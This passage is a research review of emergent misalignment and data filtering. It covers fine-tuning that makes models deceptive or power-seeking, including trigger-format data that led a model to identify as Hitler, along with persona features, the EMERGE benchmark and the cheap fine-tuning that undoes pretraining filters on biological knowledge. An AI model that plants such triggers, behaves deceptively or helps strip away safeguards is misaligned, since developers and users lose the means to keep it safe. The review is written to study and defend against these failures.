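Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 training steps with four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the general misbehaviour almost as much, to 0.5 per cent of answers, but the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

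Larger amounts of good data did not remove conditional misalignment either. Dubiński and colleagues took a misaligned GPT-4o and trained it further on 10,000 harmless chat examples, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41 per cent, about ten times as high as without it. This rate is small, but the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt.

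In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question whether the quick recovery happens because the examples are good. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again.

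Their study covers one model and mainly one dataset, so it does not refute the GPT-4o result. But it raises the same doubt about that result, because secure code and health advice can differ from insecure code in length and style as well as in quality. To show that good behaviour is what realigns a model, an experiment would have to keep length and style fixed.

### Outdated bird names and other harmless-looking data

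Harmless training examples can also change a model's behaviour broadly. In *Weird Generalization* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on requests to name a bird, each answered with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use. The model took on a general 19th-century character. Marks and colleagues report, for example, that it said the United States has 38 states. The examples never mentioned a date, but someone living at that time is more likely to use the old bird names.

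In another experiment from the paper, the new character was harmful. The dataset had 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. Each answer was innocuous on its own, so a reviewer checking them one at a time would have found nothing to remove. The dataset also had 3,000 ordinary examples, but only the 90 questions asked for the answer in a special format. After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on these data, it identified itself as Hitler in 31 per cent of cases when asked for its name in that format. It also gave misaligned answers to 11 per cent of general questions in that format.

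In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) repeated the bird experiment with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b. They put the name Michael in front of every request that had an outdated answer. With 600 such examples, at most 10 per cent of the answers to general questions from "Michael" sounded like the 19th century. They then added 20,000 requests from "James" or "Alice", answered with bird names from the same book that are still in use. The rate for "Michael" rose to 71.9 per cent in Qwen and 77.3 per cent in Gemma, but stayed low for other users. The language model that judged the answers was lenient, so the increase is more reliable than the exact percentages.

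Both the number of outdated names and their share mattered. When Clarke and colleagues used 100 of these examples instead of 600, but kept the total number of examples and training steps the same, Gemma's rate was only 7.7 per cent. Of the types of added data, modern names for the same species had the strongest effect, while general instructions had none.

All this is the reverse of what dilution should do. Clarke and colleagues explain it with a simple regression model. Every outdated answer comes with two features that could account for it, the bird task and the name Michael. The task is a much larger part of the input, so the smallest change that fits the data links the old-fashioned style to the task. Ordinary conversation does not involve naming birds, so the style does not appear there. The modern examples have the same task without the old style, which leaves the name Michael as the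 better explanation, and that name can occur in any conversation. The share of the trait that appears in ordinary chat with "Michael" is then

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

where n_p is the number of examples with the trait, n_c is the number without it, and q measures how similar the two tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c stand for the model's resistance to linking the trait to the task and to the name. For illustration, the researchers set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 examples of the trait and nothing else, L is about 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matched examples without the trait raises it to 76 per cent.

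The formula explains the general pattern of the results, but not the cases where a model learns the trait without any contrasting data. GPT-4.1 did this with the bird names, and Gemma did it in some of Clarke and colleagues' other experiments when trained on enough examples. Those other experiments involved subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated outputs. The bird names came from a book, so they show that the effect of contrasting data does not depend on subliminal learning.

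### Selecting a persona

Marks and colleagues use their persona selection model to explain both the code and the bird results in terms of characters learned in pretraining. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Training then makes the assistant more like such a character. A malicious or sarcastic character could write insecure code that nobody requested, and those traits affect answers on every subject. If a teacher requests insecure code, any helpful assistant could write it.

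Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity as the model processed pretraining text, then used it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning on bad examples. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased the most on the test questions. They then strengthened or weakened these features one at a time to see which changed the model's behaviour.

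The feature with the strongest effect responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine most influential features respond to sarcasm. The toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5 per cent of a dataset was bad, before tests showed any misalignment. There is more direct evidence in the reasoning of o3-mini, which, after being rewarded for wrong answers, sometimes called itself a "bad boy" or used the names of characters that users invent to get around a chatbot's rules.

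In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62 per cent of answers misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents from a pretraining dataset for text related to these features and found stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the characters come from pretraining, although the text that activates a feature may not be the text that created it.

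*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives some evidence that different bad datasets affect the same parts of a model. It compares three separately fine-tuned models by their attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Three of the five heads that mattered most were the same in all three models. Restoring the top heads' original outputs reduced misalignment much more than restoring those of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

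Li and colleagues dispute the idea of a general evil persona. Earlier work had found that models misaligned by different datasets changed internally in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues compared these directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Olmo 3.1, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, whereas removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.28 per cent.

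These results fit better with the idea that bad datasets bring out a range of characters than with the idea that they all bring out the same evil one. Wang and colleagues themselves found that models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Dubiński and colleagues go further, suggesting that a model can learn conditional personas, which appear only in certain contexts.

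The evidence from model internals may also be biased. Marks and colleagues point out that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those formed later. If so, researchers would tend to find features that support the persona account and miss others.

### Why a general rule may be easier to learn

The persona account does not explain why a model trained on bad financial advice starts to misbehave more broadly, when learning only to give bad financial advice would fit the training data just as well. Anna Soligo and colleagues argue that the general solution is more efficient and more stable, and that gradient training reaches it more easily (cited in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). If they are right, training would favour the general solution for the same reason that it can favour a simple rule over a more complex one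 in Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' analysis.

Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They found no run that had learned the bad advice at least as well as another run but was clearly better behaved in general. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the narrow examples, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. These results are consistent with the claim that the general solution is easier to reach, but varying the schedule is a limited search, and all the runs may have reached similar solutions.

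Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment supports the same conclusion. Supervised examples contain a lot of information about how a malicious assistant writes, which a model might simply copy, whereas a reward is a single number and carries far less. Training with rewards still led to broad misalignment, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the behaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

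If models learn the general rule only because nothing in the data contradicts it, harmless examples should narrow it. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were harmless. Models trained on mixes with 10 to 30 per cent fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But GPT-4o trained on the 20 per cent mix gave misaligned answers in 8.7 per cent of cases when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and in 4.3 per cent when asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry. The harmless recipes prevented misbehaviour on general questions, but it still spread from fish recipes to other topics connected with the sea.

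### Overlap of internal activations

Another explanation is based on activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. If two prompts produce similar activations, training that changes the response to one is likely to affect the response to the other. Li and colleagues tested whether this similarity predicts where misalignment will appear. Before fine-tuning the model, they measured how far its activations for each of 822 user questions were from the average for the training prompts. They then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for harmfulness.

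The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. The researchers grouped up to 20 questions at a time and reported the result from the best layer of the model. Both choices make the relationship look stronger than it would be for single questions, but the pattern did appear in many layers.

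Distance also hardly predicted the effect of small changes to a prompt. Li and colleagues added a few random words or word fragments to the end of a question, which sometimes changed the harmfulness of the answers a great deal. A direction that they fitted to the harmfulness scores on the 822 questions predicted these changes better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and test prompts in similar directions. The shifts tended to be more similar when the two sets of activations had overlapped more beforehand. The activations before fine-tuning predicted only 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how harmless the later answers were, and this correlation cannot prove that overlap causes bad behaviour to spread.

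Li and colleagues regard their distance measure as further evidence against the persona account. When they used a system prompt to tell models to be evil, without fine-tuning, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was close to zero. But the correlation varied widely between models. In Olmo, it was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning on insecure code. In Gemma 3, it was 0.69 with the prompt and −0.84 after fine-tuning. The comparison therefore does not separate the two accounts as cleanly as Li and colleagues suggest.

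Overlap and persona selection may explain different parts of the effect. Overlap can help predict which questions fine-tuning will affect, but it does not explain why the answers turn malicious, or why the same insecure code has so little effect when a teacher asks for it. The persona account addresses both points, but is less able to explain misbehaviour that depends on the format of the prompt.

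Some of the damage may have a simpler cause. Further training can weaken what a model learned in earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the upvoted ones caused some. Since the upvoted answers were meant to be good, bad intent isn't an obvious explanation for the misalignment they caused.

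### Eight behaviours and matched controls

Most studies measure emergent misalignment by a single rate, often from just eight questions, with a language model as the judge. Domingues and colleagues built a larger benchmark, EMERGE, with 3,202 test items on eight behaviours: deception, sycophancy, discrimination, hallucination, abusive content, dangerous content, hostility to humans, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they measured the change as a fraction of the largest increase possible:

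shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise in deception from 50 to 75 per cent, for example, gives a shift of 0.5. For 12 of the 13 datasets, a control model was also trained on the same prompts with good answers. The average shift in these controls was close to zero, so the basic effect holds in a much stricter test than the original one. The content of bad answers can change how a model behaves on other subjects, and most of that change is not due to the prompts or to fine-tuning in general.

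The size of the effect varies enormously between models, however:

| Model | Average shift | Deception | Sycophancy | Change in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −5.9 |
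| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since a model that knows less gives more wrong answers. The deception figures also need care because the original models already gave deceptive answers to between 46 and 70 per cent of the test items, which leaves little room for an increase. From a starting rate of 60 per cent, Gemma 4's shift of 0.425 would be a rise of 17 points.

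Domingues and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned models the eight questions that most earlier studies had used. The resulting rates were a good guide to the overall size of the shift, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but not to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The insecure-code dataset scored zero on the eight questions when averaged over the models, which would suggest that it had no effect on them, but it produced a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

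How often the effect occurs is less clear. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so they could not check whether a shift would recur. Schreiber and Goldstein did repeat the training in a replication cited by *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), and found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly at the largest sizes. In EMERGE, by contrast, size made no clear difference.

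The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B does not prove that newer models are immune, because the bad examples may have had less opportunity to change this model than the others. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned it with adapters, which changed the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. The other 48 layers use a different mechanism to pass information along the text, and the adapters did not change that mechanism.

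## Removing documents before pretraining

Emergent misalignment comes from bad examples in fine-tuning, after the model has learned most of what it knows in pretraining. Developers can also intervene earlier, by removing documents from the pretraining data. They mostly do this to keep a model ignorant of a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is especially useful when the model is open-weight, because anyone can download its weights and train it further. Post-training can teach such a model to refuse questions about weapons, but further training can undo this. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that earlier safeguards of this sort consistently failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. They tested whether a model that had never been trained on documents about the subject would withstand more fine-tuning.

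### The steps of a filtering pipeline

A developer first has to define what the filter should remove. O'Brien and colleagues chose knowledge related to biological threats and measured it with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions cover harmless facts that are close to dangerous ones, so the researchers could describe their methods openly. The makers of the test also supply 24,453 scientific papers on its topics, which served as examples of what to remove. The filter then worked in four steps:

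1. **Flag.** A language model extracted key terms from the papers to make a blocklist. A text search flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms. More than 90 per cent of documents had fewer and passed without further checks.
2. **Check.** A small classifier read each flagged document and estimated the probability that it was on target. The researchers had trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, including ordinary biology papers, so that it would not object to biology in general.
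3. **Apply a threshold.** The filter rejected documents whose probability was above a set value.
4. **Remove and replace.** The researchers made up for the rejected documents so that every model trained on the same amount of text. In midtraining, they used flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the research group that led the project, reports a blocklist of about 6,000 terms and a dataset of more than 400 million documents. Building the filter and running it on all the data took only 0.83 per cent as much computing as training one model. The text search takes very little computing, and it leaves less than a tenth of the documents for the classifier to process.

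### Missed documents and good documents lost

A filter can miss documents on the target subject and remove good documents by mistake. Recall is the share of target documents that it removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are on the target subject. Changing the filter's threshold usually improves one and worsens the other.

Suppose a dataset has one million documents, of which the developer wants to remove 10,000. A blocklist flags 95 per cent of these target documents and 8 per cent of the others. The developer can remove every flagged document, or only those that a classifier also rejects. With a high threshold, the classifier rejects 80 per cent of the flagged target documents and 2 per cent of the other flagged documents. With a low threshold, it rejects 98 per cent and 40 per cent respectively.

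| Rule for removal | Target documents missed | Good documents lost | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, high threshold | 2,400 | 1,584 | 76.0% | 82.8% |
| Classifier, low threshold | 690 | 31,680 | 93.1% | 22.7% |
| Blocklist alone | 500 | 79,200 | 95.0% | 10.7% |

Lowering the threshold catches another 1,710 target documents but also removes about 18 good documents for each one. Dropping the classifier catches only 190 more and removes 250 good documents for each. Good documents are so much more common than target documents that even a small error rate removes a lot of them.

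O'Brien and colleagues also had to choose between removing too much and too little, and they deliberately removed too much. With a threshold of 0.5, their filter removed 2.02 per cent of the midtraining documents. They lowered the threshold to 0.0105, which raised the share to 4.96 per cent. The blocklist alone would have removed 9.36 per cent.

OpenAI had done the same with DALL·E 2, a program that generates images from text. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explained in 2022 that a developer can always teach a model more later, but making it forget something is much harder. OpenAI's filters for violent and sexual images removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, although most of the removed images did not break the company's rules.

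It is also hard to know in advance how well a classifier will work as a filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, compared several classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on texts written by Claude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

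Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so Chen and colleagues combined it with the small classifier in a two-step filter. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. The small classifier worked better on its own. Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones used in the test. If so, the test had the weakness that D'Amour and colleagues described, because it could not distinguish a classifier that recognises dangerous documents from one that recognises Claude's way of writing about them.

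### How much knowledge a filter removes

To measure the effect of their best filter, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch. Both models in a pair saw the same number of examples, but one saw filtered data and the other did not. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

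(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Accuracy on ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly, nor did performance on prose, code or general knowledge. The results for mathematics were noisier. However, the unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above chance, so it had little dangerous knowledge for filtering to remove.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, until the unfiltered one answered half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Some of that success did not require any biology, because always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent. The researchers therefore used two harder versions of the test. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other, a cloze test, has the model rate each answer separately without seeing the alternatives. They compared several combinations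 of filters:

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

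In the cloze test, all the filtered models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In the multiple-choice test, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, perhaps partly because they could still rule out unlikely options. Removing more than 8 per cent of the pretraining documents did little harm to general ability, so EleutherAI concluded that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much.

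O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information. They had Claude rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the results into midtraining. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and training on the false papers often raised the test scores. They suspect that the papers made the model familiar enough with biology to guess better.

Other attempts at filtering have gone less well. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. They think filters work better for whole fields of science than for niche topics. But developers often do not publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to explain why one filter worked and another did not.

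### Filtering tokens instead of documents

The information a filter is meant to remove often appears in documents about something else. For example, an article on hydroponic farming may briefly mention the bacteria that cause food poisoning. A document-level filter has to keep or remove the whole article, but a token-level filter can remove just the passage about bacteria.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this approach on medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They wanted models that knew little medicine but as much biology as possible. Normally, a language model learns to predict every token in a document from the tokens before it. Rathi and Radford gave each token a weight m, which was 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others, and trained the model to minimise

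loss = − Σ mₜ · log p(token t | earlier tokens)

With these weights, the model isn't trained to predict the medical tokens. The tokens still serve as context for the rest of the document, so the model may learn something from them. In a stricter version, the researchers also replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder, which hides them completely but leaves gaps in the text.

They needed a classifier that could judge single tokens. To get labelled examples, they used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Wang and colleagues used to find persona features. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medicine-related features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They used these labels to train a classifier that needed much less compute and read the text in both directions, since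 a word like "virus" could refer to medicine or computers.

Rathi and Radford then trained models with 521 million weights on data from which they had filtered 3 to 50 per cent of the tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did. This advantage of token filtering grew with model size. After strict token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. After document filtering, it did no better than one trained with about 1/30. Token filtering slightly reduced the largest model's scores in biology, but not in other sciences.

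When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, because it removes nearly all the medical text but leaves a good part of everything else. A large enough model can learn what it needs from what is left. But the more text Rathi and Radford removed, the worse the models became at other subjects too.

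### Restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well the effect of filtering lasts by fine-tuning their models on the biology papers used to define the filter. This training ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than any comparable earlier test. The filtered models improved, but EleutherAI reports that they still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model.

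For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training method disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes text on a dangerous subject. A small amount of fine-tuning on the papers undid the effect. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid it, even though such text restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models. Circuit breaking evidently suppresses knowledge that the model still has, whereas a filtered model has to learn that knowledge from scratch.

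In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a less encouraging result about models that learn from proteins instead of text, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to fill in hidden parts of the chain. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without proteins from viruses in the training data.

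The filter mainly affected predictions for viral proteins, and its effect grew with the size of the model. In the largest models, it lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins, but left predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models' predictions improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered models' did for viral proteins, compared with 99 per cent for other proteins. Much of the loss on viral proteins came from a single family of viruses, which the unfiltered models had learned especially well.

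Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. Even for the largest model, this took only 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU, which would cost $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Scores on a few tests did not recover completely, and the models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was small compared with the ability they regained.

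### Why the findings on durability differ

O'Brien and colleagues call their filtered models tamper-resistant, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not durable. Much of this disagreement arises because they compare filtering with different things. In the first study, filtering lasted more than ten times as long as post-training safeguards, but those safeguards were very weak. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' full fine-tuning runs would cost about $50, and that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. The true cost may be higher, because the filtered models had not fully caught up by the end of the original test, but it would still be small.

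O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning probably has the equipment and skill to run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material could be harder to obtain. Maiwald and colleagues' figure of $80 excludes the cost of finding or preparing data, which is reasonable for protein sequences because most of them are public.

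The protein models were also fine-tuned on more data, about 1.3 billion tokens. That is over four times as many as in Deep Ignorance, although the counts are hard to compare because a token is an amino acid in one case and a piece of a word in the other. Maiwald and colleagues mainly measured how well a model predicted sequences similar to its new training data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts, so a model had to absorb a fact from a paper and recall it in another form. Recalling facts this way may be slower to learn, but neither study tested that explanation.

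It is unclear how the computing needed to undo filtering would change for much larger models. In the protein models, full recovery took about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations at 650 million weights and between 14 × 10¹⁸ and 24 × 10¹⁸ at 3 billion. Larger models learned faster from each step, but the filter had left them further behind. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining. However, they gave larger models more pretraining data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. The two results may be compatible, because a smaller share of a much longer pretraining run can still be more computing in total.

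Rathi and Radford's comparison of filtering with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining, also shows that the type of filter matters a lot. In their largest models, reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as reversing unlearning, while reversing strict token filtering took 13 times as many.

### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A user may be able to restore the missing knowledge without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on summaries of the biology papers. The filtered models did little better than chance, but with the relevant summary in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. Filtering had removed the facts but not the general ability to read and use them. A search tool could therefore make up for much of the missing knowledge, although a user who can find the right document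 may not need the model.

Circuit breaking made up for this weakness, since models with both protections did poorly even when the answer was in the prompt. But no combination of protections withstood fine-tuning together with the summaries. Filtered models' ability to use information in the prompt could be useful in a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's service. The developer could train one filtered model and give only trusted users access to a database with the missing information.

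### How removal changes the balance of what remains

Filtering also changes the proportions of the data that remains. OpenAI found this when it compared image generators trained on filtered and unfiltered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered data produced more images of men than of women, while the one trained on filtered data produced almost only men. After filtering, the word "woman" became 14 per cent less frequent in the captions, and "man" became 6 per cent less frequent. The filters targeted only violent and sexual images, but the original data may have shown women more often in sexualised contexts, and the classifiers may also have been biased.

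To remedy this, OpenAI reweighted the remaining images, much as balanced training does for small groups. The company illustrates the method with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50 per cent of the cats and 75 per cent of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting every dog picture twice restores the balance.

With real images, nobody has a complete list of the groups that a filter affects. OpenAI therefore trained a second classifier on equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered datasets, to guess which dataset an image came from. Each remaining image then got the weight

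w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

In the cats and dogs example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so an image of a dog has a weight of 1/2 divided by 1/3, or 1.5. An image of a cat has a weight of 1/2 divided by 2/3, or 0.75, so dogs again count twice as much as cats.

This second classifier must not be too accurate. A perfect one would learn exactly which images the filter accepts. Because these are all more common in the filtered dataset by the same factor, it would give them all the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI chose a simple classifier that recognised broad categories but could not identify the individual images the filter would remove.

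After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1 per cent of their original values, and the model's images were much closer to those of the unfiltered model. For the next version, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI also relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst categories, partly to remove fewer pictures of women.

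A text filter can have the same effect. If it removes many harmless biology papers along with the dangerous ones, the model will train on less science overall. Developers can also restore the balance by replacing the removed papers with approved scientific documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did in midtraining. This works only for imbalances that the developer knows about, whereas OpenAI's classifier could also detect some imbalances that nobody had listed.

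### Knowledge and tendencies

Nearly all these experiments measure what a model knows or can do. Filtering works well on facts because a model that has never read a particular fact usually cannot work it out from other text, so its score falls to chance. Filtering affects tendencies, such as willingness to deceive, differently. If a filter removes the documents that show one kind of response, the model still responds in some way, and how it responds depends on the remaining documents and its prior.

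O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish precise knowledge from general habits. Precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove most of them. Habits such as being rude or complying with harmful requests require no specialist knowledge, and a model may pick them up from many kinds of text. They suggest this is why filtering out toxic text had worked less well. Maini and colleagues, for example, had found that models trained on data filtered this way were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers, possibly because a model needs some familiarity with harmful behaviour to avoid it.

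Rathi and Radford did test one tendency, refusing medical questions. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both types. After strict token filtering, the model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. After document filtering, it refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The models learned different rules from the same refusal examples, depending on what was in their pretraining data.

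Rathi and Radford think that the token-filtered model learned to refuse whenever a prompt contained words it had never been trained to predict. That rule is easy to learn when a subject has been filtered out, but it would not help a model recognise toxic text, which consists mostly of ordinary words. The model was also bad at telling medical fields apart, so developers could not easily teach it to refuse questions about infectious disease but answer those about neurology.

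Chen and colleagues suggest, as do Rathi and Radford, that filters could also make models less inclined to misbehave, for instance by removing texts about how AI systems might deceive people. Neither group tested this, and a lower score on questions about weapons or medicine is not evidence for it.

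## Why filtering fine-tuning data often leaves the behaviour in place

Developers have far fewer examples to check in supervised fine-tuning than in pretraining. But several experiments in 2026 found that when a model picks up a bad habit at this stage, deleting the responses that show the habit and training again often doesn't remove it, even when the filtering is careful.

### Where Gemini's safety traits come from

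Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (June 2026) investigates which training stage gives Gemini its safety-relevant traits. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, trained them on Gemini's usual supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data without reinforcement learning, and compared them with the finished products. They tested the models on ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, and a programming task that a model could cheat on, and also ran them on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The SFT-only models behaved much like the finished ones, so most of these traits seem to come from pretraining and SFT together.

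The researchers do not extend this claim to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. Reinforcement learning can change such traits, as when it made o3-mini broadly misaligned. The similar scores may therefore mean only that Gemini's reinforcement learning did little for safety, or that the tests did not detect its effect. Even so, the result makes SFT data an attractive place to intervene. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists the study among Google DeepMind's efforts to find alignment methods that the Gemini teams can use in production.

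### Why a trait might survive filtering

Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind took up the problem in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, published on 14 June 2026. They consider several explanations:

- The filter misses mild versions of the trait, and the model generalises from these to stronger ones.
- The student picks up the trait through subliminal learning, from responses that seem unrelated to it.
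- The student infers a persona from the remaining responses, and that persona includes the deleted trait. In another version of this idea, the data teach the model that it is Gemini, and it then behaves as it expects Gemini to behave from its pretraining text.
- The prompts are at fault. They may leave the situations where the trait appears to the model's prior, and deleting examples does not fill that gap. An odd selection of prompts could also mislead a model. If every prompt were a trick question, for example, even perfect answers might teach it something strange.
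- Pretraining has fixed the trait so firmly that no SFT data would remove it.

A developer can test these explanations by keeping the prompts and the pretrained model the same and changing only the teacher (the model that writes the responses). If the prompts or pretraining are responsible, the trait should appear with any teacher. If it disappears with a different teacher, something in the responses must have caused it.

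### Changing the teacher

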